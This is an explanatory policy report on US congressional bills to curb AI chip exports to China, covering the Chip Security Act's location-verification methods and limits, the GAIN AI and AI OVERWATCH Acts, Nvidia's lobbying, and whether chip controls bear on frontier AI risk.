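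## What would the Chip Security Act require, and can a chip's location be verified?

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, would have the Commerce Department require a way to check that advanced AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another barred country. Unlike the Pentagon's rules for its suppliers, it would apply to anyone who exports the chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. His main Democratic partner is Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist with a background in chip design, and Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version, S. 1705. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to put the bill into the FY2027 defense act, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, although they had not released the text by December 4.

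Exporters already need a license to send the most capable AI chips to many countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, reviews the application, which names the buyer and the destination. Once the chips have arrived, BIS has no routine way to check whether they are still there. Smugglers exploit this by buying chips through a company in a permitted country and then shipping them on to China, a practice called diversion.

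### How chips get to China

*Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, calls the diversion of chips to China "indisputable" but says its exact volume is unknown. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, CAIS Action Fund, gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced chips in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The group wants the bill to pass, but officials have also described the problem as large. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, called smuggling to China "just a fact" and worried that what his office catches is "just the tip of the iceberg". According to the Action Fund, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has claimed there is "no evidence" of diversion.

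In March 2026, a week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on the bill, prosecutors accused a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, of diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the bill new urgency. In his statement on the vote, *UNANIMOUS*, Huizenga cited what appears to be the same case, in which the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. He also cited indictments from the previous fall over chips sent to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

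The indictment's allegations are unproven, but if prosecutors are right about Super Micro, checking foreign buyers' paperwork is not enough, because a senior person at the American seller can also be a smuggler.

Legis1, a legislative news service, reported that the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party had investigated DeepSeek and found that it appeared to use restricted Nvidia chips, which might have come through shell companies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes how Huawei allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. The Chip Security Act would probably not have stopped that, because its drafts since July 2025 exempt companies that only make chips to other firms' designs.

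The government already tracks some shipments. Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers* relayed a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put location devices in selected shipments they thought were likely to be diverted. This can produce evidence for a trial, but only if investigators suspect a shipment before it leaves.

### How the bill changed

The bill's first text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It identified covered chips by their export-control numbers, chiefly 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. It did not specify how to verify location. Export license holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target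 of tampering.

The first text also ordered a study of further measures, two of which went well beyond verifying location. One was "workload verification", or checking what a chip is computing. The other was changing how a chip works after someone has acquired it illegally, which could include disabling it. If Commerce found any further measure worthwhile, it would have had to make exporters use it within two years.

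U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft substitute dated July 15, extended the 180-day deadline to a year and listed four acceptable methods:

- inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic statements by a US-headquartered company that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds reliable enough.

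Under the July draft, the bill also could not be read as an order to require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area.

Huizenga then proposed much the same terms for the FY2026 defense act. The discussion draft of August 29, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), left out the study of workload verification and of ways to change illegally acquired chips. The draft was unfinished. It still contained a bracketed question from the drafters about what record Commerce was supposed to keep, and it made the report on one assessment due a year before the assessment itself.

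On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new substitute by 42 to 0, according to the official action reproduced in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, although Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. The substitute's main requirement, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, was to determine whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern", not exactly where the chip was. It also strengthened the reporting duty. An exporter who never looked for diversion would have had little to report under the 2025 texts, but the March text required Commerce's final rule to mandate a report whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted.

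The version of the Chip Security Act that Huizenga offered for the FY2027 defense bill in June 2026 begins with an assessment (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

1. On the day of enactment, Commerce starts assessing possible methods and their costs, in consultation with industry and outside experts.
2. By day 210, it reports to Congress on the methods it plans to propose.
3. By day 270, it publishes draft rules.
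4. Within a year, it issues a final rule and requires a security method for every covered chip that goes abroad.

This version is weaker than the committee's in two ways. The March text required verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it only to the extent Commerce recommends, so cautious recommendations would limit the rule. The June text also provides that the final rule "may" include a duty to report failed checks, which the March text made mandatory. But the June text defines the covered chips more carefully, including products designed or marketed for data centers and excluding ordinary processors and network switches.

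| Version | Chips covered | Method | Duty to report diversion | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Chips and computers under listed export-control numbers | Location verification of any kind | License holders, on credible information | 180 days |
| July 2025 draft | Same, but Commerce may narrow the list to AI data center products | Four listed options | Same | One year |
| August 2025 defense amendment draft | Same as July | Four listed options | Same | One year |
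| March 2026 substitute | Export-controlled AI chips | About four options, chosen by Commerce | Required whenever a check fails to rule out diversion | One year |
| June 2026 defense amendment | Data center AI chips | Four options, which may vary by region and company | Optional for Commerce | Report in 210 days, rule in one year |

Rehman, a blogger who supports an international pause on AI, guesses that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. No sponsor has confirmed that, but Huizenga said the bill benefited from "industry feedback". Legis1 listed Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Google and the Semiconductor Industry Association among the organizations engaged on the bill, along with 31 lobbying firms.

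Under the June text, Commerce has two years to assess better methods and another two to require them, so a stronger check might not be mandatory until four years after enactment. The May 2025 text allowed three years in total.

### Timing a reply

The option that has attracted the most technical work is ping-based verification. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip. The chip sends back a reply that proves its identity, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

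greatest possible distance = (200 km per millisecond × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server.

Suppose Commerce licenses a shipment for a data center near Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 km away. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan and about 2,600 km from Shenzhen, on the mainland.

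- The chip replies in 10 milliseconds. It is within 1,000 km of Singapore, so it cannot be in Hainan or Shenzhen.
- A smuggler moves the chip to Shenzhen. The signal now needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip, and no trick with the software can bring that down to 10.
- The chip replies in 30 milliseconds. It is somewhere within 3,000 km, which includes Shenzhen, but it could also be at the licensed site on a slow connection. The reply settles nothing, and someone has to follow up.

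The check is thus better at proving that a chip is outside China than at proving that it is inside. A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it arrive faster than physics allows, so tampering with the timing only makes the chip look farther away. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged the method hard to fake, though much less precise than GPS. But GPS works badly for this purpose because satellite signals often cannot get through data center walls and a smuggler can imitate them, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

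Low precision matters less under the 2026 versions than it did under the 2025 texts. A 10-millisecond reply that places a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore cannot show that it is still in the licensed building, or even in Malaysia, because that circle also includes the Indonesian capital, Jakarta. All three 2025 texts would have required a report if a chip moved to the wrong building. The two 2026 versions cover only diversion to destinations of concern, which the June text defines as countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce names. A 1,000 km circle is often enough to tell whether a chip is in one of those countries. More landmarks would narrow the area, because the chip must lie inside the circle around each of them.

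### How the check can fail

The timing is the strong part of the system, and most of its weaknesses lie elsewhere.

According to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, advanced chips already have a feature called remote attestation that lets them prove their identity to a distant verifier. A chip does this with a secret key stored inside it. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer near Singapore could send fast, correctly signed answers on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. How hard the key is to extract depends on how well the chip protects it.

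The distance formula also assumes that the signal travels through fiber. Radio signals and satellite laser links travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who wanted to account for these faster links would use that speed. The 10-millisecond reply would then allow a distance of up to 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip that stops reporting would be suspicious, but that would not prove smuggling, because some lawful data centers keep their machines offline for security. A chip that stays where its license allows would pass every location check, even if a Chinese customer were renting it over the internet.

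The requirement only partly covers chips already abroad. It applies whenever someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a smuggler who traded an older chip after the rule took effect would violate it. But an older chip that has not changed hands since then would not need a security method, so BIS might not notice if a smuggler moved it.

CSET found that location verification would give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also found that the limits on the method's value had received too little attention.

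### Inspections and software reports

An inspector reading serial numbers in a data center can confirm that particular chips are there more precisely than a timed reply can. But inspections are slow and become harder to sustain as exporters ship more chips. CSET compared the options on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favored a central ping system backed by inspections when a ping raised suspicion. It rated this above inspections by mail or video and above software that inventories machines.

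The bill calls for "periodic" audits, and Rehman objected that a cheater who knows the date can arrange the site before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. Commerce could fix the problem in its rules, because the June text does not prohibit unannounced visits.

Allowing an American company to provide a statement suits the large cloud providers, which run their own data centers abroad and have reputations to lose. This option also depends most on the company's honesty. The June text requires the company to certify that it has continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, and Commerce must accept that certification.

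In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer described another kind of software check, in which machines regularly confirm that their neighbors are still present. This shows that the machines are still together, but not where they are. To evade the check, a thief would have to move the whole group at once, which is harder than taking a few servers.

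### What tests have shown, and what Nvidia already has

Developers have demonstrated the timing method on real hardware. The Heritage Foundation reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and the CAIS Action Fund also cites working prototypes. These show that a chip can answer a landmark and that the delay gives a usable distance. They are weaker evidence about whether the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips while smugglers try to defeat it. CSET recommended that regulators first let each company choose its own method, so that industry could test the options before BIS settled on any.

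In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across data centers. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), an account of an MIT Technology Review article, said the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling. A tool that customers run for their own benefit is unlikely to catch customers who are smugglers. To catch them, it would have to report to Nvidia or the government, and customers would have to be unable to turn the reporting off.

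In the same account, Foster said that Nvidia representatives had told him the company could carry out the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) also quotes him as saying "They never put anything in writing", but that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster is a sponsor recalling a private conversation, so his account is weak evidence alone, but the demonstrations on H100s also suggest that the requirements can be met.

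### Objections

Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and critics fear that any feature that lets an outside server communicate with a chip would give hackers something to attack. The bill says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or anything that would meaningfully weaken a chip's cybersecurity. It does not ban them, and the June text preserves any other enforcement powers Commerce has. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, therefore overstates the protection when it says the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The worry also had some basis in the original bill, which ordered a study of changing how illegally acquired chips work, but that study was gone by August 2025.

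The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking could not work at scale, because the chips sit inside servers, often in complicated facilities, where a location means little without context. The criticism applies better to the first bill than to the current one. None of the four methods requires following a chip in real time, and an exporter that could not make pings work might use inspections instead, if Commerce allowed it.

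The available cost estimates cover different things. The 2024 IAPS paper estimated that a software-only timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's "non-trivial" cost is for a system that also includes inspections. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the March version would require ten more BIS employees and $12 million through 2031. It also estimated that a new duty to supply information would cost companies less than $214 million a year, the level at which a federal mandate counts as large. It did not count the cost of the security methods themselves, because exporters already need a license and the budget rules do not treat new license conditions as a mandate. Congress therefore has no official estimate of what the main requirement would cost chipmakers.

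Chipmakers also fear losing sales to Chinese rivals if foreign buyers dislike American tracking. The CAIS Action Fund replies that BIS now has to choose between restricting exports broadly and letting through shipments that might be smuggled, and that verification would let it approve more. The bill's first version included the same argument, with a prediction of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The budget office predicted the opposite, that the bill would lead BIS to deny more licenses. Both predictions could be right for different buyers, but the bill does not guarantee easier licensing for anyone. The August 2025 draft would have had Commerce develop faster licensing for chips with improved security features, while the June 2026 text mentions only unspecified incentives.

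The June text would let Commerce waive any requirement if it found that the security methods put an undue burden on American companies, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers could not deal with competition from foreign chips. All three conditions would have to hold, and Congress would get 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis.

Privacy objections are easier to answer for the ping than for the rest of the bill. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the timing method as not giving an exact location or exposing the data a chip is processing. But Commerce could also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, which foreign customers may mind more than a signal to a server. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules would work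 in countries with strict data laws and to prioritize confidentiality in any later improvements. CSET suggested that a trusted third party, certified by BIS, should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This might also reassure buyers who would not want Nvidia or the US government to run them.

### Would location checks help to limit AI training?

To enforce a limit on AI training, a government would need to know where the computing power is. Large training runs need thousands of advanced chips, which are easier to count than copies of software because they are physical objects that few companies can make. An estimated 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If each performed 10^15 operations a second and all were in one data center, together they could pass 10^26 operations in just over eight days. A good record of chip locations would make such a data center harder to hide.

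The bill allows Commerce to keep a record of where exported chips are. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". IAPS recommended combining the timing method with a central chip registry for a different purpose, to help regulators check that chips were not in restricted places.

The bill's sponsors make no such argument. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Chairman Brian Mast talked about the Chinese military, Huizenga about preventing smuggling, and John Moolenaar about defending the American lead over China. Even the CAIS Action Fund, whose parent organization warns that AI could cause human extinction, does not mention training limits in its case for the bill. It cites Chinese weapons, the surveillance of Uyghurs, the AI race and American exports. It may have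 thought these arguments would persuade more members of Congress, though it has not said so. Conservative supporters such as the Heritage Foundation and FDD Action, in its *Action Alert* (2026), also present the bill as a way to stop smuggling.

The bill's text would not support a training limit very well either. The June version does not apply to chips inside the United States, which controls 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity by the CAIS Action Fund's own figure. The record would therefore leave out most of the machines that American frontier developers use. It would also show where a chip was but not what it was computing. The original bill's study of workload verification came closest to addressing that gap, but it was removed in the summer of 2025. Romney's 2024 bill would have gone further toward a record usable for safety purposes by requiring owners of the largest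 data centers in the United States to report their locations.

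## Why did chip export bills fail in 2025 and advance in 2026?

Congressional leaders have agreed to put three chip bills into the FY2027 defense act. One is the Chip Security Act, and the other two would temporarily ban sales of the best AI chips to China and restrict the machines that make such chips. A year earlier, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act, the main chip bill of 2025, out of the FY2026 act after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Many of the same senators made much the same case in both years, but by December 2026 Nvidia had lost most of its standing in Congress and expected no revenue from China, and the new ban largely copied the administration's own policy.

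### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Banks led the GAIN AI Act, whose backers included Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Senate included it in its version of the FY2026 defense act, which passed 77 to 20 on October 9, 2025. It would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers give American customers priority for their powerful AI chips before selling them in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

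The rule would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese buyers. Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 of a certain chip in a quarter. If American buyers want 120,000, Nvidia can't sell any to China. If they want 90,000, it could sell the other 10,000 there, if it also had an export license. The rule would have come close to a ban during a shortage and had very little effect during a glut.

Amazon and Microsoft, which compete for the same chips, supported the bill. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others, and that the bill therefore addressed a problem that did not exist.

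Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also made his case in person in closed meetings on December 3, 2025, as Brown (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* said that he argued to the president against the GAIN AI Act and warned that state AI laws would harm innovation and national security. Both sides were therefore using the security argument. Bloomberg Law reported before 1 p.m. that day that lawmakers had left the bill out, so Nvidia's earlier lobbying probably mattered more than the meetings.

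Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* put the cost of a broader campaign to sell chips to China at $10 million. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led the campaign and spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Lutnick.

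The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and that probably mattered more than the lobbying money. The House's defense bill did not include the act, so it could survive only if the leaders who settled the final text chose to keep it. They worked in private, and no member had to vote publicly against the act.

### What the H200 decision set off

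On December 8, 2025, five days after the GAIN AI Act was dropped, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit earlier export limits. The administration still barred Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

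Members who wanted tighter limits already had a replacement for the GAIN AI Act in the SAFE Chips Act, which Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons had just proposed. For 30 months, it would have required the Commerce Department to refuse licenses for chips better than those China could already buy.

Representative Mast introduced another bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on December 19. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the bill is modeled on the process for arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before chips at least as capable as the H20 went to an adversary, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond. Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, so the bill did not have to wait for a hearing. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

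The H200 decision therefore helped the bill's sponsors. Opponents of the GAIN AI Act could deny the shortage it was meant to address, but after December 8, Republicans could object to a specific sale that the administration planned to approve.

### The 2026 bills

Besides the Chip Security Act, four bills made up the chip agenda in 2026.

| Bill | What it targets | Main tool | Progress by December 7, 2026 |
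|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Sales of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern | An 18-month ban on the best chips, and a 30-day review of others | House committee approved its version in January; in the Senate's defense bill since July; in the agreed package |
| MATCH Act | Foreign machines for making advanced chips | 150 days for allies to match US controls | In the agreed package |
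| Remote Access Security Act | Chinese companies that rent chips abroad | New powers for the Commerce Department | House passed it in January; language on the same subject is in the agreed package |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Smuggling | Rewards for informants | Senate passed it in May |

#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30, 2026, with three Democrats, including Warren, and two Republicans as original cosponsors. It would require a license to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips to a country of concern, such as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, according to Prokerala's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). It would also forbid blanket approvals, which let a company make many shipments without a separate review of each.

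Negotiators then added to it. Faisal, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the version in the package would bar Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to these countries for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.

The ban is the stronger of the two parts because officials could not waive it case by case. If Trump signed the act at the end of December 2026, the 18-month ban would expire at the end of June 2028, nearly seven months before his term ends. The administration could then decide on exports for itself again unless Congress renewed the ban.

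The review is weaker than it sounds. In the arms-sale process on which Mast modeled it, a sale would go roughly like this:

1. The administration notifies Congress that it intends to license the sale.
2. The sale waits for 30 days.
3. To stop it, both chambers must pass a resolution.
4. The president can veto the resolution, and it then takes two-thirds of each chamber to override him.

Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution of disapproval. In 2019 it passed three against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed them and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Under a similar review of chip sales, a president could sell H200s with the support of just over a third of one chamber. The review would still make the administration defend each sale publicly, and a month's delay can matter to a buyer.

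#### The MATCH Act

A country that cannot buy advanced chips can try to make them, but it needs specialized machines. The main suppliers include the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The US already limits American toolmakers' sales to China, and the toolmakers have complained that foreign rivals pick up the business they lose.

The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of this foreign equipment and give partner countries 150 days to align their own controls. If it became law at the end of December 2026, they would have until the end of May 2027. The Commerce Department already claims authority over some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. The pressure on allies presumably comes from the possibility that it could extend that claim to more machines after the deadline.

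Servicing matters almost as much as new sales, because chipmaking machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, and a factory cut off from both gradually loses output. Negotiators softened the servicing restrictions, and Faisal reported that ASML and similar companies would need US permission to service restricted tools in China rather than being banned outright. The effect will therefore depend on how often the Commerce Department grants permission. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its revenue this year, so the company and the Dutch government have a strong reason to seek permission.

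#### The Remote Access Security Act

Export law mostly covers things that cross a border. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center and uses them over the internet imports nothing, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated the rental as an export. Checks on the chips' location would not detect such rentals either.

In November 2026, Chinese companies were trying to rent more Nvidia-powered computing outside China because they feared Washington would soon cut off that access, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times.

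Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department the power to stop such rentals. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The bill would not require the department to use that power, which may help explain the lopsided vote. In the Senate, David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the remote-access language that negotiators put into the AI OVERWATCH provisions.

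#### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner sponsored this bill, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, runs a similar program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

Rewards suit this kind of smuggling because warehouse staff and accountants see its invoices and shipping records, which investigators learn about only if someone tells them. Chipmakers also have little reason to oppose the bill, since it puts no new limit on what they may sell. The Senate passed it in May 2026, but it is not among the three bills in the defense package, and there is no known House vote on it.

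### Into the FY2027 defense act

Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 through the manager's amendment, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. His office said it would write the administration's ban on the most advanced chips into law for 18 months. Senate Democrats blocked the defense bill that month over the war in Iran, not chips.

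The bill was now about where the GAIN AI Act had been in October 2025, and the chipmakers tried the same approach. In late September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. The source is a minor site, but its account fits what Nvidia had done a year earlier.

Democrats worried about the president as well as the companies. When Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, that month, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Warren and Kim held a news conference to press him on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). The administration can trade away its own rules in talks, but it can't trade away a statutory ban, at least until the ban expires.

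In early November, news organizations reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. The US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia partner, of helping China get restricted chips, and it suspects Alice Huang of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Jensen Huang resigned and returned as chief executive 11 days later.

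Lawmakers and advocates immediately said that chip laws had become more likely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026). Speaker Johnson said there was "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports to China. His tone had changed since September, when he said that AI companies could police themselves, although he was talking about different bills then. A Senate aide told Reuters that congressional Republicans were keen to attach new limits to the defense act.

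Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed by December 3 and that the last lawmaker whose consent they needed was Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. Scott first signaled his support that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. He did so shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang.

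### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia began to make concessions a few days before the hearing. On November 30 it announced new programs for national security and export compliance (Bangura 2026, *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*). One new rule requires foreign "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to adopt Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia can use to track processors for US government audits. The requirement is a more serious check than the optional version of 2025, but it depends on Nvidia to enforce it against its own customers.

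House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. At the Senate hearing two days later, he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had previously said there was no evidence of this. Huang maintained that the company had followed the export rules.

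Huang's view of the bills is less clear. When Banks reminded him of the 2025 lobbying campaign and asked, "now you're saying you're for it?", Huang said he did not recall the comment. In his prepared testimony, he wrote that he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough until recently.

Nvidia also has less to lose than it did. It has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200s there, even under license. It still earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips in China last quarter. A ban on Blackwell-class chips would not affect those sales, though the 30-day review might, depending on the threshold in the final text. Because Blackwell-class sales to China are already forbidden, accepting the ban would cost Nvidia little now, but the company would give up the chance to persuade the administration to allow them before mid-2028.

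### Trump's position

Trump does not appear to have endorsed the package, and no veto threat has come to light. He has been friendly to Huang throughout, and in mid-November he said bringing him back to Nvidia "isn't a bad idea" (Combs, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*). The Commerce Department completed an AI export rule the same week, which let the administration show it was acting without Congress. Lutnick had been under attack for declining to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, and Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to push him out.

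Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) includes interviews with two people who expected the president to accept the chip measures. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more defense spending and money for the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the bills would pass at up to 65 percent. He expected a deal in which Trump kept Huang at Nvidia and lawmakers got more control over chips.

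West's argument is plausible but too strong. Trump vetoed the FY2021 defense act in December 2020, and Congress had to override him. Lee reported in July that Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until the SAVE America Act, a disputed voter-ID bill, reached his desk. House Republicans arranged to attach that bill to the defense act.

A late veto is a bigger risk than it was in 2020 because of the calendar. A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, and if Congress adjourns for good before then, an unsigned bill dies. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so if the defense act reached Trump after about December 22, he could block it by not signing it, and Congress could not override him.

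The ban itself should be easier for him to accept than the GAIN AI Act was, since the administration already forbids Blackwell sales. The incoming White House press secretary has described chip exports to China as "banned by law", according to a December 7 Prokerala headline. For now the ban is only a regulation, which the administration can rewrite.

### Why 2026 went differently

The scandal does not fully explain the change. The AI OVERWATCH Act entered the Senate's defense bill four months before the scandal, and two of the other bills had each passed a chamber by the end of May. But the GAIN AI Act had also been in a Senate defense bill, and it still failed. The outcome in both years depended on whether anyone with influence over the final text still objected. In December 2025 the White House and Nvidia both did. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive was answering questions under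 oath, and the White House had no objection on record.

Public opinion probably helped a little. Banks said on December 5 that over 60 percent of Americans thought the country should not send China its highest-end chips. He was citing a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 64 percent agreed with a slightly different proposition, that chip trade policy should put denying China a military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad. Asked directly about strict limits on the most advanced AI chips, 57 percent were in favor and 36 percent against.

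As of December 7, no final text or vote had been reported. Bloomberg had expected leaders to release the text around the end of the previous week. Banks was still describing passage as something "we're about to do". If leaders run out of time, the sponsors will have to start again in January. Warren and Banks will both still be in the Senate, but Nvidia may have regained some influence by then.

### Would denying China chips reduce frontier risk?

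Supporters of the bills rarely mention frontier risk in the sense used in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, Scott described the danger as losing "the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026). Warren talked about the Chinese military using American technology. But there is an argument for the bills that someone worried about dangerous models could accept.

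The security argument for chip export controls starts from the fact that computing power limits what a developer can do. With fewer chips, a company trains smaller models, runs fewer experiments and serves fewer users. If China cannot buy or make enough good chips, its developers will take longer to build a model that can help with a bioweapon or attack a power grid. Fewer companies near the frontier would also mean fewer places where an accident could happen and fewer parties to any later agreement on limits.

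By a rough estimate, bills that held Chinese developers to a fifth of their American rivals' computing power could keep them about 18 months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated that better methods halve the computation a language model needs about every eight months, which implies a drop of nearly five times over 18 months. At that rate, Chinese developers could match today's American models in about a year and a half, but American models would also have improved, so the gap would remain for as long as the ratio held. This assumes that Chinese developers find or learn the same improvements at the same pace. The gap would be shorter if they copied American models through distillation, which none of the chip bills would prevent.

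A chip export ban would not keep China below 10^26 operations, the threshold in most frontier bills. The chips that smugglers may have taken there in 2024 could together pass it in little more than a week. Chinese developers can therefore already build models around that size, with whatever dangers appear in them, and the export bills would mainly affect how far past the threshold they can go.

Some critics say chip bans feed a race. Scott's opening statement at the hearing is an example of the language that worries them: "Sitting this race out is not an option." A senator who believes that will also find it hard to support a rule that slows American developers down. Defenders of the ban can answer that a company with an 18-month lead could use three months for testing and still be ahead. But as with the AI security readiness bill, nothing would require companies to do so.

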